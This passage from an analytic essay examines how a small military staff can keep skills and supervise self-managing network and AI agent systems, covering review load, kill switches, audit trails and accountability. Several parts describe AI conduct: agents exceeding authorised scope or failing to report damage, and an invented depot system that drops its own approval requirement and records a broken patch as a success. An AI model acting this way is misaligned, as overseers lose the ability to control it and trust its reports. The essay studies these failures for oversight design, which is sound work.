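*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections: the patients differed between the two periods, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The first objection is weaker than it sounds because the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The last is only partly right, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, much like the main measure, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas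 did not fall at all.

The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which would be easier to correct.

A newer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

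| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Their later rate without AI looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears once the researchers adjust for differences between patients and between doctors. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error includes a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

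Neither study closely matches network administration. Colonoscopies are frequent and depend on sustained visual attention, while rebuilding a failed network is rare and depends on diagnosis. The Polish result is a reason to test administrators without their tools, but it is not an estimate of how much skill they will lose.

Evidence from programming is closer to this case. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar code library, some with AI help and some without. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that there were 52 participants and that the AI group was weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. It describes the participants as novices, while the other paper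 describes them as professionals.

Participants who handed the work to the AI learned less than those who used it to engage with the problem. But they chose how to use it, so the stronger learners may have chosen the better method. The trial also tested how well people learned something new over a short period, so it is more relevant to junior administrators than to experts who may forget what they know.

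Other studies find that the way people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it. The harm occurred mainly among participants who asked for solutions rather than hints. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use gained skill more slowly, but there was no such pattern among users linked to elite competition teams. That study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the difference.

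In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants' results while using AI consistently overstated how well they did afterwards on their own. A unit's daily record with its tools is therefore a poor guide to its ability without them, though a military manager could easily rely on it. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

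### The case that skill need not be lost

People also forget rare tasks when no automation is involved. Christine had never moved those tables, and Facebook's engineers had never rehearsed losing the whole network between their data centres. If staff had never practised for an emergency, they have little skill to lose when a self-managing system is introduced.

People can also learn from using a tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a learning session did better than other students on a later test without it. They gained about a quarter more from the session, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises what appears to be the same experiment and reports that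 students who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the AI write text lost their gains when it was taken away.

A self-managing system could ask a junior administrator for a diagnosis before revealing its own. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggested that new automation should start by recommending changes, and carry them out itself only once administrators were comfortable with its advice. Both methods take people's time, so they reduce the saving in staff.

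The most practical reply is that a force can use the hours it saves to train its people. Like redeployment, this works only if the force keeps them.

DISA says it is investing in training. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports a November speech by its director, Stanton, about "zero trust" networks, which continuously check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Stanton said that expecting a military headquarters to run such a network without training was "a dream", and that DISA was developing the training alongside the technology. He had told the Senate in March that readiness was his first priority, according to *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton on Network Warfare Shift, Zero Trust* (Edwards, 2026).

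Stanton's plan addresses a weakness, since people cannot supervise a network they do not understand. But Harper gives no figures for hours of training or people trained, and the training he describes is in operating the new equipment. Stanton also said the department must automate configuration changes. If it does, administrators will need separate practice at making those changes by hand.

The Army's acquisition workforce, which buys its equipment, has already lost expertise, though not because of automation. In June 2026 Aliyah Harrison described the results of a 10 per cent cut in an article published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Army made the cut partly by encouraging people to leave, and the uneven losses left some areas critically short of talent and others with people to spare.

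Many senior experts and early-career staff left. Harrison calls the result a "bathtub" in experience levels, with gaps in mentoring and in the supply of future leaders. The Army is retraining people for new roles, sometimes outside their specialties. The same could happen to administrators if a force encouraged its experts to retire while software replaced its junior posts. The Army's loss of acquisition staff also affects administrators, because those staff negotiate the contracts that set what administrators may repair.

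### When the supplier holds the key

An expert administrator who traces an outage to a defect in a self-managing system's planning software needs the source code, the tools to build a new version and usually a signing key to correct it. Without the key, the machines will reject the new version as unauthorised. The supplier normally holds all three. F-35 maintainers had a comparable problem because contractors owned much of the aircraft's technical data.

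Under American law, the government's rights to technical data depend largely on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, it generally gets unlimited rights. If the contractor paid, the government can normally still get the data it needs for operation and maintenance, but not detailed manufacturing data. These rights are of little use if the contract doesn't require the data to be delivered. The Pentagon usually buys commercial software under the supplier's ordinary licence, which seldom includes the source code. Administrators who rely on commercial network software may therefore have weaker rights to technical information than mechanics do.

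Supporters of a military "right to repair" want contractors to give the forces fair access to the parts, tools and information needed for repairs. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, introduced a bill to require this in July 2025. They argue that troops now wait for contractors to do work, at taxpayers' expense, that the troops could do themselves. Industry groups reply that companies put their own money into designs, and that forced disclosure would discourage commercial firms from selling to the Pentagon.

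Both the House and the Senate included repair provisions in their drafts of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, but negotiators removed them before the act became law in December 2025. Hegseth had told the Army in April 2025 to seek repair rights in its contracts. That can work for new purchases, when suppliers are competing, but the Army has much less bargaining power over equipment it already depends on.

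Even a strong right to repair would have limits for self-managing software. The supplier's next update could overwrite a local correction, or the supplier could refuse to support a modified system. Someone on the staff would also have to understand the code, so the right is most valuable to a force that has kept its experts. Experts can do little with a sealed system, so a force that wants to recover without its supplier has to pay for both the experts and the right to repair.

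### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier and a customer can also disagree about what the customer may do with a system. Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon, including for classified work. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Pentagon officials argued that the law and the elected government should set the limits on military operations, and that commanders could not depend on a company's permission in a crisis. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for weapons that act without human control, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

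On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can also restrict how defence contractors use its products. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Neither court had yet given a final ruling.

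An administrator who used Claude to patch servers could have lost the tool even though the argument had nothing to do with that work. Here the customer ordered the cutoff, but a supplier could cause the same problem by withdrawing a model, changing its terms or going out of business.

Before replacing an AI agent, staff would have to test the new one on their own network and learn its typical mistakes, because success rates in the *Incident-Arena* tests described earlier ranged from 26 to 59 per cent depending on the model. Six months may be enough for that if staff can keep the network running in the meantime. Otherwise, the force has very little room to negotiate with the supplier or leave it.

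### Keeping the ability to take over

*Manual drills* are the most direct protection, provided they include faults staff do not expect. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Hawley similarly wanted instructors to give Patriot crews "tough cases" instead of set routines. A useful network drill might disable the automation, plant two unrelated faults and leave an error in the written procedure.

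Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Administrators could likewise repair some routine faults themselves. If people repaired 9 of the 45 faults that software handles in the earlier example, a staff of eight would average 1.75 repairs each a year instead of about 0.6. Each of those 9 repairs would take an hour instead of two minutes, so the network would lose almost nine more hours of service a year. Practising on a copy of the network would avoid that loss, but someone would have to keep the copy up to date.

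Rotation can spread this experience. A force could send administrators from a highly automated centre to a site where people still do much of the work by hand, and bring them back after a few months. Rotating them out of network work altogether has the opposite effect, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

A *minimum expert core* is the smallest number of experts the force will keep, however well the automation performs. Suppose each expert has a 30 per cent chance of being unavailable on any given day because of leave, illness, training or travel. With two experts, both are away on about 33 days a year. With three, all are away on about 10 days, and with four, on about 3. These figures assume absences are unrelated, so shared holidays or a job offer to the whole team would increase the number of days with no expert available. The force also needs enough junior posts to supply replacements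 for experts who leave.

*Escrowed code* reduces dependence on a supplier. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the product. The deposit is of little use if it is out of date or nobody can turn it into working software, so the contract should require regular updates and a test in which the force's own staff build and install the program from the deposited code. For AI models, keeping a second model that the force can run on its own equipment may be easier, since companies guard their most advanced models closely.

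The force can check all these measures at once with a *measured time to rebuild*. It wipes an isolated copy of an essential service, then times whoever is on watch as they rebuild it from backups and written procedures, without automation or help from the supplier. In the earlier example, automation reduced total downtime only if people could recover from a general failure within 87 hours, and this test would show whether they can. The force should run it before cutting any posts and repeat it every year with a different watch, because the best team's time is a poor guide to how an ordinary watch would perform.

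## Can a small staff supervise a system that changes itself?

Staff who can rebuild a network by hand must also spend time checking whether software is damaging it. If they approve every change the system proposes, they use up the hours that automation should have saved, but if the system makes changes without approval, they learn of a bad one only after it has broken something.

### Six hundred changes a day

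If a self-managing system at a network centre proposes 600 changes a day and a person needs four minutes to review each, review takes 40 hours a day. That requires about seven people if each can manage six hours of careful reading in a shift. Keeping seven people on duty every day of the year takes about 12 posts, assuming eight-hour shifts and 1,700 working hours a year per person, whereas the most automated centre in the earlier example had eight people in total.

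Two reviewers with 12 hours between them have an average of 72 seconds for each of 600 changes. That is long enough to read which server the software would alter and the stated reason, but probably not to check that the reason is true.

The reviewers could concentrate on the riskiest changes instead. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 30 riskiest takes 10 of their 12 hours, and in the other two hours they can sample 30 of the remaining 570. If each of those 570 has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the network receives five or six bad changes a day, and the sample has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one. The reviewers would come across a bad change roughly every four days, and in that time more than 20 others would go through unread.

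This approach also requires ranking the changes by risk, which the system usually does itself. If the software has an inaccurate model of the network, it may rate its worst change as routine. Engineers can reduce this danger with fixed rules, such as classing any change to backups or passwords as risky regardless of the software's score.

Grouping identical changes helps more. If 400 of the 600 changes are the same patch on 400 machines, people can approve it once. That leaves 201 decisions and about 13 hours of review, which is close to what two people can do. But one mistaken approval then affects all 400 machines.

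### Why reviewers miss bad changes

These figures assume that reviewers recognise a bad change when they look at it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 36 programmers, who each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

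The programmers found and fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the two reviewers at the network centre did equally well, the chance that their daily sample exposed a bad change would fall from 26 per cent to about 11 per cent.

Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the gap overstates the value of slow reading. Both figures also include the time the agent took to write the code. Even so, programmers who missed the defect spent nearly five times the 72 seconds available to the two reviewers.

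The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. The groups were small, but the result supports keeping experts rather than people who only know the tool.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows when the machine is usually right. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they read less carefully when they were busy or had seen the AI do well. In the experiment, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the effect may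 be much smaller than it looks. It is still worrying because people reviewing a good self-managing system see a long run of correct changes before each bad one.

*Alert overload* means people receive more warnings than they can investigate. The Army's AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time, according to an Army official quoted by The Vanguard USA. The official gave no false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much. If a network recorded a million events a day, ten of them hostile, the software would find about nine. If it also flagged one harmless event in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and more than 99 per cent of its alerts would be false. Investigating those false alarms at four minutes each would take about 67 hours.

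People also lose track of what the network is doing, which Bainbridge considered separate from knowing how it works. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army release reposted by EIN Presswire, quotes an officer as saying that a new tool lets one analyst "act as many". Soldiers now assess threats that the tool has identified instead of digging through data to find them. This should speed up their work on those threats, but soldiers who never look at the rest of the data have little chance of noticing what the tool missed.

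A reviewer with 72 seconds has to rely on explanations, which can mislead when they sound right. AI agents sometimes reach a correct diagnosis through reasoning that the evidence does not support, so they can presumably defend a wrong one equally well. A reviewer learns more by checking one factual claim against the server, such as whether its memory was full, than by reading a longer explanation.

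Standing rules are a common way to reduce the number of decisions a supervisor makes, but they may not improve those decisions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these excessive actions. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

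The rules did little because people avoided committing themselves, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. The comparison between the groups is imperfect, since Yan assigned some of the later recruits only to the group with rules. Some approvals were also reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the rates to 32 and 61 per cent, so the gap remains. Trained administrators may well do better than these volunteers, but a military policy of asking a human about anything serious could have the same weakness, because it postpones the decision to a moment when the human is busy.

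### Project Griffin

The Army plans to use this kind of supervision on its own part of the Pentagon's network. In August 2026 it asked companies for an AI system, under a pilot called Project Griffin, that would respond to attacks by isolating computers or blocking traffic. The Army's sensors produce so much data that analysts struggle to respond in time, according to IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. That is a good reason to automate the response, but it also suggests that the same analysts could not review every response the system makes.

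According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, the solicitation requires the system to keep a complete audit trail and let administrators set "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly it may respond. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels of response within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse the commands agents have sent to security tools. These commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

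The Army received 108 submissions in about a week and narrowed them to ten, then two. Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. The solicitation is evidence of which controls the Army considers necessary, but it is not evidence that any company has built them or that they work under attack.

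Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference in October that the system would respond "within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or together with one, MeriTalk reported. In the first case people supervise the system, and in the second they may have to approve its actions. The two arrangements need very different numbers of staff. The Army had not yet decided which actions agents could take alone.

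Caution is justified, because AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope. Pugh acknowledged such fears but argued that adversaries would use the technology anyway. Delay also does harm. If the system wrongly isolates 20 office computers for every intruder it stops, and each mistake takes up half an hour of someone's time, staff lose 10 hours of work per intruder. Many commanders would accept that on an office network, but few would if one of the 20 computers ran an air-defence radar.

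### What should justify more autonomy

Hermann, who expects DISA to need all its present staff, described a gradual route to automatic defence. At first, people would approve the response rules that AI writes. The next step, he said, was "starting to feel comfortable" with a rule taking effect immediately. He also said the Defense Department was not yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale. It needed to know how to accredit such decisions and how to be sure an adversary had not poisoned or hijacked the AI, according to MeriTalk.

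Eubank has a similar plan for the agents that Task Force Lexington builds. People still approve all the agents' work, and a governance board at Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and said that none of the agents had strayed so far, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026). He attributed this to the command's tight framework. If he is right, the clean record is evidence for the framework, and the command should not use it to justify loosening those controls.

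The checking may also be less thorough than it sounds. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 850 hours. If checking takes only 5 per cent as long as doing the work, a reviewer needs about seven working days to check two days of the agent's output. A daily check-in could cover only a small part of that output.

Counting bad changes is a better test than asking whether staff feel comfortable, because people become comfortable after a run of successes whether or not they checked them properly. If 300 changes of one kind go through and none is bad, the command can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such changes are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent are bad, it needs 3,000 changes with none bad.

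| How often the system makes this kind of change | Time to collect 300 | Time to collect 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times a day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10 times a day | 1 month | 10 months |
| Once a week | Nearly 6 years | Over 57 years |

Evidence therefore builds up quickly for routine changes and hardly at all for rare ones, which are often the most dangerous. A force could reasonably let software block suspicious addresses by itself after a few months. It will probably never see enough cases of the software rebuilding the login service, and will have to rely on drills in a copy of the network.

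The counts also depend on how many bad changes the reviewers notice. If they notice 39 per cent, as the programmers did, they need about 760 apparently clean changes instead of 300. The command could measure this share by planting known bad changes in the queue and recording how many the reviewers stop. Reviewing six planted changes a day would take them 24 minutes. Feedback from these tests may also improve their work. In the experiment with programmers, the catch rate for hidden defects rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw the results of their first three tasks, although practice probably accounts for some of the rise.

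A system that changes itself poses a further difficulty, because its past record is that of an earlier version. Eubank's agents retrain after mistakes, which may correct one fault and introduce another. The command should therefore repeat at least some of the tests after each retraining, and whenever a supplier changes the underlying model. An enemy can also look for circumstances in which the system fails. Ordinary operation, however long, will not reveal these, so testers have to look for them as an enemy would.

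Eubank has said his command needs a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents, according to Breaking Defense. It should cover withdrawing autonomy as well as granting it. If the command decides in advance which failures will return a task to human approval, it will not have to argue about them after an incident. It must also keep enough reviewers to resume the work, so it cannot abolish their posts as soon as it grants the autonomy.

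### When a kill switch causes an outage

Griffin's kill switch would stop agents' pending actions but not undo completed ones. At PocketOS, deleting the database took nine seconds. A speed limit gives people time to use the switch. If software may isolate at most five computers a minute and the person on watch takes ten minutes to understand what is happening, a faulty rule cuts off up to 50 computers in that time. Without the limit, it could cut off every computer on the base.

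Stopping a change halfway can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose the software is moving 800 machines to a new encryption key, and someone stops it after 400. The two halves of the network can no longer communicate with each other, even though nothing was wrong with the change.

Some networks also need constant automatic work to keep running. Suppose software renews the certificates that 2,000 devices use to prove their identity, and each certificate lasts 24 hours. If administrators switch off all automation at noon, every device will lose access by noon the next day unless someone intervenes. Renewing the certificates by hand at two minutes each would take 67 hours of work. Amazon's server leases ran out in a similar way in 2025.

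In the same outage, however, Amazon's engineers restored capacity by switching off just one function, the automatic transfer. A force should therefore have a separate switch for each function as well as a master switch, and engineers should define safe points for stopping each function. The switches must also work when the main network is down, for the same reason that emergency repair access must.

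An attacker may want the defenders to turn the system off. If he can trick it into isolating enough healthy computers, the person on watch will probably do so, and the real attack will then meet no automatic defence. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot units in 2003 had a similar effect.

### What an undo function cannot reverse

Rolling back a change doesn't reverse what happened while it was in effect. The table lists some common actions that administrators and automated defences take, though Griffin wouldn't perform all of them.

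| Action | What undoing it restores | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | The connection | Messages and time lost during the block |
| Restart a computer | The service | Traces of an intruder held in memory |
| Install a patch | The old version, if it can still read the data | Secrets stolen after the flaw reopens |
| Delete files | Files held in a separate backup | Anything newer than the backup |
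| Send data outside the network | Nothing | Control over who has the data |

Administrators can remotely reconnect an isolated computer only if their commands can still reach it. If isolation also cuts the link they use to manage the computer, someone must go to it in person, as technicians had to do after the CrowdStrike failure.

Later changes also complicate rollback. At 600 changes a day, a system will have made about 300 more by the time staff discover a mistake 12 hours later. Reversing only the bad change may break later ones that depend on it, while restoring the whole network to its earlier state discards all the later changes, most of which were good.

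Given these limits, reviewers could use their time better by giving the most attention to each change that cannot be undone. If only 10 of the 600 daily changes are irreversible, two people can give each of them 20 minutes and still have more than eight hours for the rest. Engineers would have to classify the commands in advance, but whether a command is reversible can depend on the circumstances. For example, a deleted file can be recovered only if there is a recent backup that somebody has tested.

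### What an audit trail is for

Griffin's agents must create or update a service ticket for every action. At 600 a day, spending four minutes reading each ticket would take the same 40 hours as approving the changes. An audit trail is therefore a poor way to catch mistakes as they happen, but administrators need one to work out which of several hundred changes caused a fault.

A small staff can use a record of an agent's actions to supervise it only if software outside the agent's control writes that record, because Kaya and colleagues found that agents do not always report the damage they cause. The record should also be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can alter it.

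A list of commands is not enough either. If an agent isolated a server because of a false reading, investigators need that reading, which may have disappeared by the next day. They also need to know what the agent assumed when its instructions were incomplete, and where it departed from them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitoring software can find such choices when the agent did not point them out to the user, and locate the evidence. With a monitor that did this reliably, a small staff could review ten doubtful decisions instead of 600 tickets.

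### Can a second system check the first?

A second automated system could review all 600 daily changes with little human labour. Suppose six of them are bad and the second system catches 90 per cent of bad changes. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, about 0.6 bad changes a day get through.

The checker might miss three of the six bad changes because they come from a flaw the two systems share, such as the same outdated map of the network. If it still caught 90 per cent of the others, 3.3 bad changes would get through each day, more than five times as many as without the shared flaw. Amazon's three Enactors gave little protection against a defect in the program they shared. A trial would overstate the checker's value if the testers planted only faults that the two systems did not share.

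Referring doubtful cases to a person helps only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted software tools by their consequences, so that a rule could block, for example, all tools that delete things. It failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in forbidden categories. Because the classifier was confident about most of its errors, sending its low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11 per cent. Doing so also raised unnecessary requests from 4 to 7 per cent. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. But Griffin's confidence thresholds could fail in the same way, and the Army should check how often the system is confidently wrong before relying on them.

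Buying the checker from a different supplier removes some shared flaws, but the two models may still have been trained on much of the same public material, and both will use the same logs, which an attacker may have altered. Fixed rules are more independent. A rule that blocks any command to delete the last backup works regardless of the agent's assessment of the network, although it cannot determine whether a new routing plan is sensible.

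Even a checker that catches every excessive action may leave the decision to a tired or hurried person. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model screened the assistant's actions and referred all seven excessive ones to the user. Users approved 46 per cent of them.

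## Who answers for a change that no person made?

Some bad changes will get past the reviewers and the automatic checks. When one does harm, somebody has to explain and fix it, and the force has to decide whether anyone deserves punishment. An invented case shows why this is difficult when software chose the change.

### A patch that stops deliveries

A self-managing system manages the servers at a supply depot. At 2.10 a.m. one Tuesday, it installs a security patch on the server that receives units' orders. The patch changes the format in which the server sends orders to an older warehouse program, which no longer processes them. The server still responds to a test message, so the system records the patch as a success. The depot's clerks see an empty list and assume that no unit needs anything. On Thursday, an infantry battalion runs out of radio batteries and cancels two patrols.

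The system was supposed to get a person's approval before patching this server. But it learns from administrators' decisions, and they had approved its last 90 requests. In August it reclassified the server as routine and stopped requesting approval, without anyone telling it to or noticing the change.

| Person | What they knew | What they could control | Their duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The delivery schedule and the system's good record | The size of the watch and which servers needed approval | Keep units supplied |
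| Authorising official | The security of the version assessed in March | Whether the system could run, and on what conditions | Judge the security risk before accepting it |
| Programme manager | That nobody had tested patches with the old warehouse program | The test plan and the contract | Deliver a system that suits the depot |
| Supplier | That the software could relax its own approval rules | The patch, the learning method and the default settings | Meet the contract and disclose known limits |
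| Watch officer | That the server appeared healthy | Reversing any change she knew to be bad | Monitor the network and respond to faults |

The commander and the programme manager each had part of the information needed to prevent the failure. The commander knew when the battalion needed its batteries but did not know about the untested link. The programme manager knew about the link but did not know that the system was now making changes without approval.

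### The responsibility gap

People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this is unfair when the machine learns. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict, even in principle, how it will behave. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves society with harms for which nobody is responsible.

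The depot's system has the feature that worried him, because the supplier wrote a method for learning from approvals, and the decision about this server came from the depot's own records. The argument would hardly apply if the system had followed fixed rules, because an engineer could have read them and found the mistake.

The weak point is that a machine's behaviour can be predictable in general even when a particular failure is not. Nobody could have known that the system would break the order server on that Tuesday, but the supplier could have known that software which drops a safeguard after a run of approvals would eventually drop one that mattered. If a system makes 600 changes a day and one in 10,000 is seriously harmful, its owner should expect a harmful change about every 17 days. Someone who installs the system knowing this rate has accepted such harm, even without knowing when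 it will come.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a system fails in a way that no competent engineer would have thought of, because there may then be nobody to blame. However, the gap he identified mainly concerns blame. Somebody must still tell the battalion what happened, restore its deliveries and correct the system, and a force can assign those duties in advance to people who could not have foreseen the fault.

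### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that people would blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

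At the depot, investigators would probably look at the watch officer first. She was on duty at 2.10 a.m., and the rules gave her the power to reverse any change. But about 200 of the day's 600 changes fall within an eight-hour watch, so she has 144 seconds to review each one if she does nothing else. The system made this change without requesting her approval and reported that it had worked.

Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a person is guilty of dereliction only if they knew or reasonably should have known of a duty and failed to perform it, whether deliberately or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The watch officer has a good defence, but she would deserve some blame, however badly others had designed the system, if a clerk had telephoned at 7 a.m. to say no orders were arriving and she had done nothing. Elish's argument is a good reason to look beyond the operator,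 but an operator can still be partly at fault.

Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an organisation under pressure to name someone may choose the person with the least power to object. Organisations don't always do this. The Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for example, criticised the crews' training, which was the Army's own responsibility.

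### The decision to field and staff the system

Armed forces traditionally answer both arguments by holding the commander responsible. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. A commander who didn't foresee the patch still answers for the decision to use the system and for how he staffed it.

Suppose the depot's commander had cut the watch from three people to one when the system arrived. Without any knowledge of machine learning, he could have asked which server failures would stop deliveries and barred the software from changing the approval rule for those servers.

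This answer is convincing only if the commander made those decisions. A higher headquarters may have imposed the system and abolished the posts, and a central agency such as DISA may have set the permissions. The commander would then answer for whether he reported the danger and made good use of the people he had left. The officials who set the staffing and the permissions should answer for the rest, because otherwise the blame would only move from junior staff to a commander who didn't make those decisions either.

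### What an authorising official accepts

An authorisation to operate is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system. The system's engineers first document its components, connections and settings. Assessors compare these with the required security controls and report any weaknesses. The official then weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system, and can refuse, set conditions or accept. Under the Pentagon's older rules, an authorisation normally lasted up to three years, and a significant change required a new assessment.

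These rules suit a system that changes a few times a year. By October, about 200 days after the official signed, the depot's system had made some 120,000 changes. The official's staff would run short of time, like the reviewers in the last section, if they checked whether each change was significant. But if they checked none, the official would be accepting the risk of a configuration that no longer existed.

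The official could instead authorise limits on what the software may do, such as which machines it may change and when it must ask for approval. Any change to those limits would count as significant. The official would then have needed to hear about the reclassification in August, two months before the patch.

*Continuous authorisation* replaces the fixed period with a steady supply of evidence. The Pentagon's 2022 memorandum allows an authorisation to continue as long as a team monitors the system's security controls, actively defends the system and develops software through an approved secure process. In September 2025 the Pentagon replaced its whole risk-management framework. Pomerleau, in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, quotes the Pentagon's complaint that the old framework was "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes".

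The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases, from design to operation, and ten principles, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) describes the main change as a move from periodic checkpoints to continuous, automated checks. The Department of Defense's *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* sets out the principles, which include critical controls, continuous monitoring and "reciprocity", meaning that officials accept one another's assessments.

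Such monitoring can detect a missing patch, an unauthorised account or signs of an intruder. At the depot it would have recorded an improvement at 2.10 a.m., because the patch closed a security flaw. Security controls do not normally check whether orders reach a warehouse. The depot could check this itself by sending a dummy order every hour and confirming that it appears on the warehouse's list. That would have exposed the fault by about 3 a.m. Reciprocity could also mislead the official if the assessment came from a depot with a newer warehouse program.

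Authorising officials are also under pressure to decide faster. Section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 introduces mandatory timelines for their work on cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In September 2026 Hegseth went further for counter-drone equipment, with a memorandum that requires approvers to count delay as a risk and give a signed explanation for any refusal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

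Requiring officials to justify a refusal is reasonable for drone defences, since troops may die waiting for them. But approval becomes the easier choice if officials must justify the refusal to superiors who want the equipment. The same rule would be riskier for a self-managing system that could interrupt supplies to every unit at once.

### An official who could not see inside

In July 2025 the Army awarded Anduril a $99.6 million contract to lead a team, including Palantir, in building a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025). The system gives commanders and their units a common store of data and the applications to use it. The team had less than a year to deliver it to the 4th Infantry Division.

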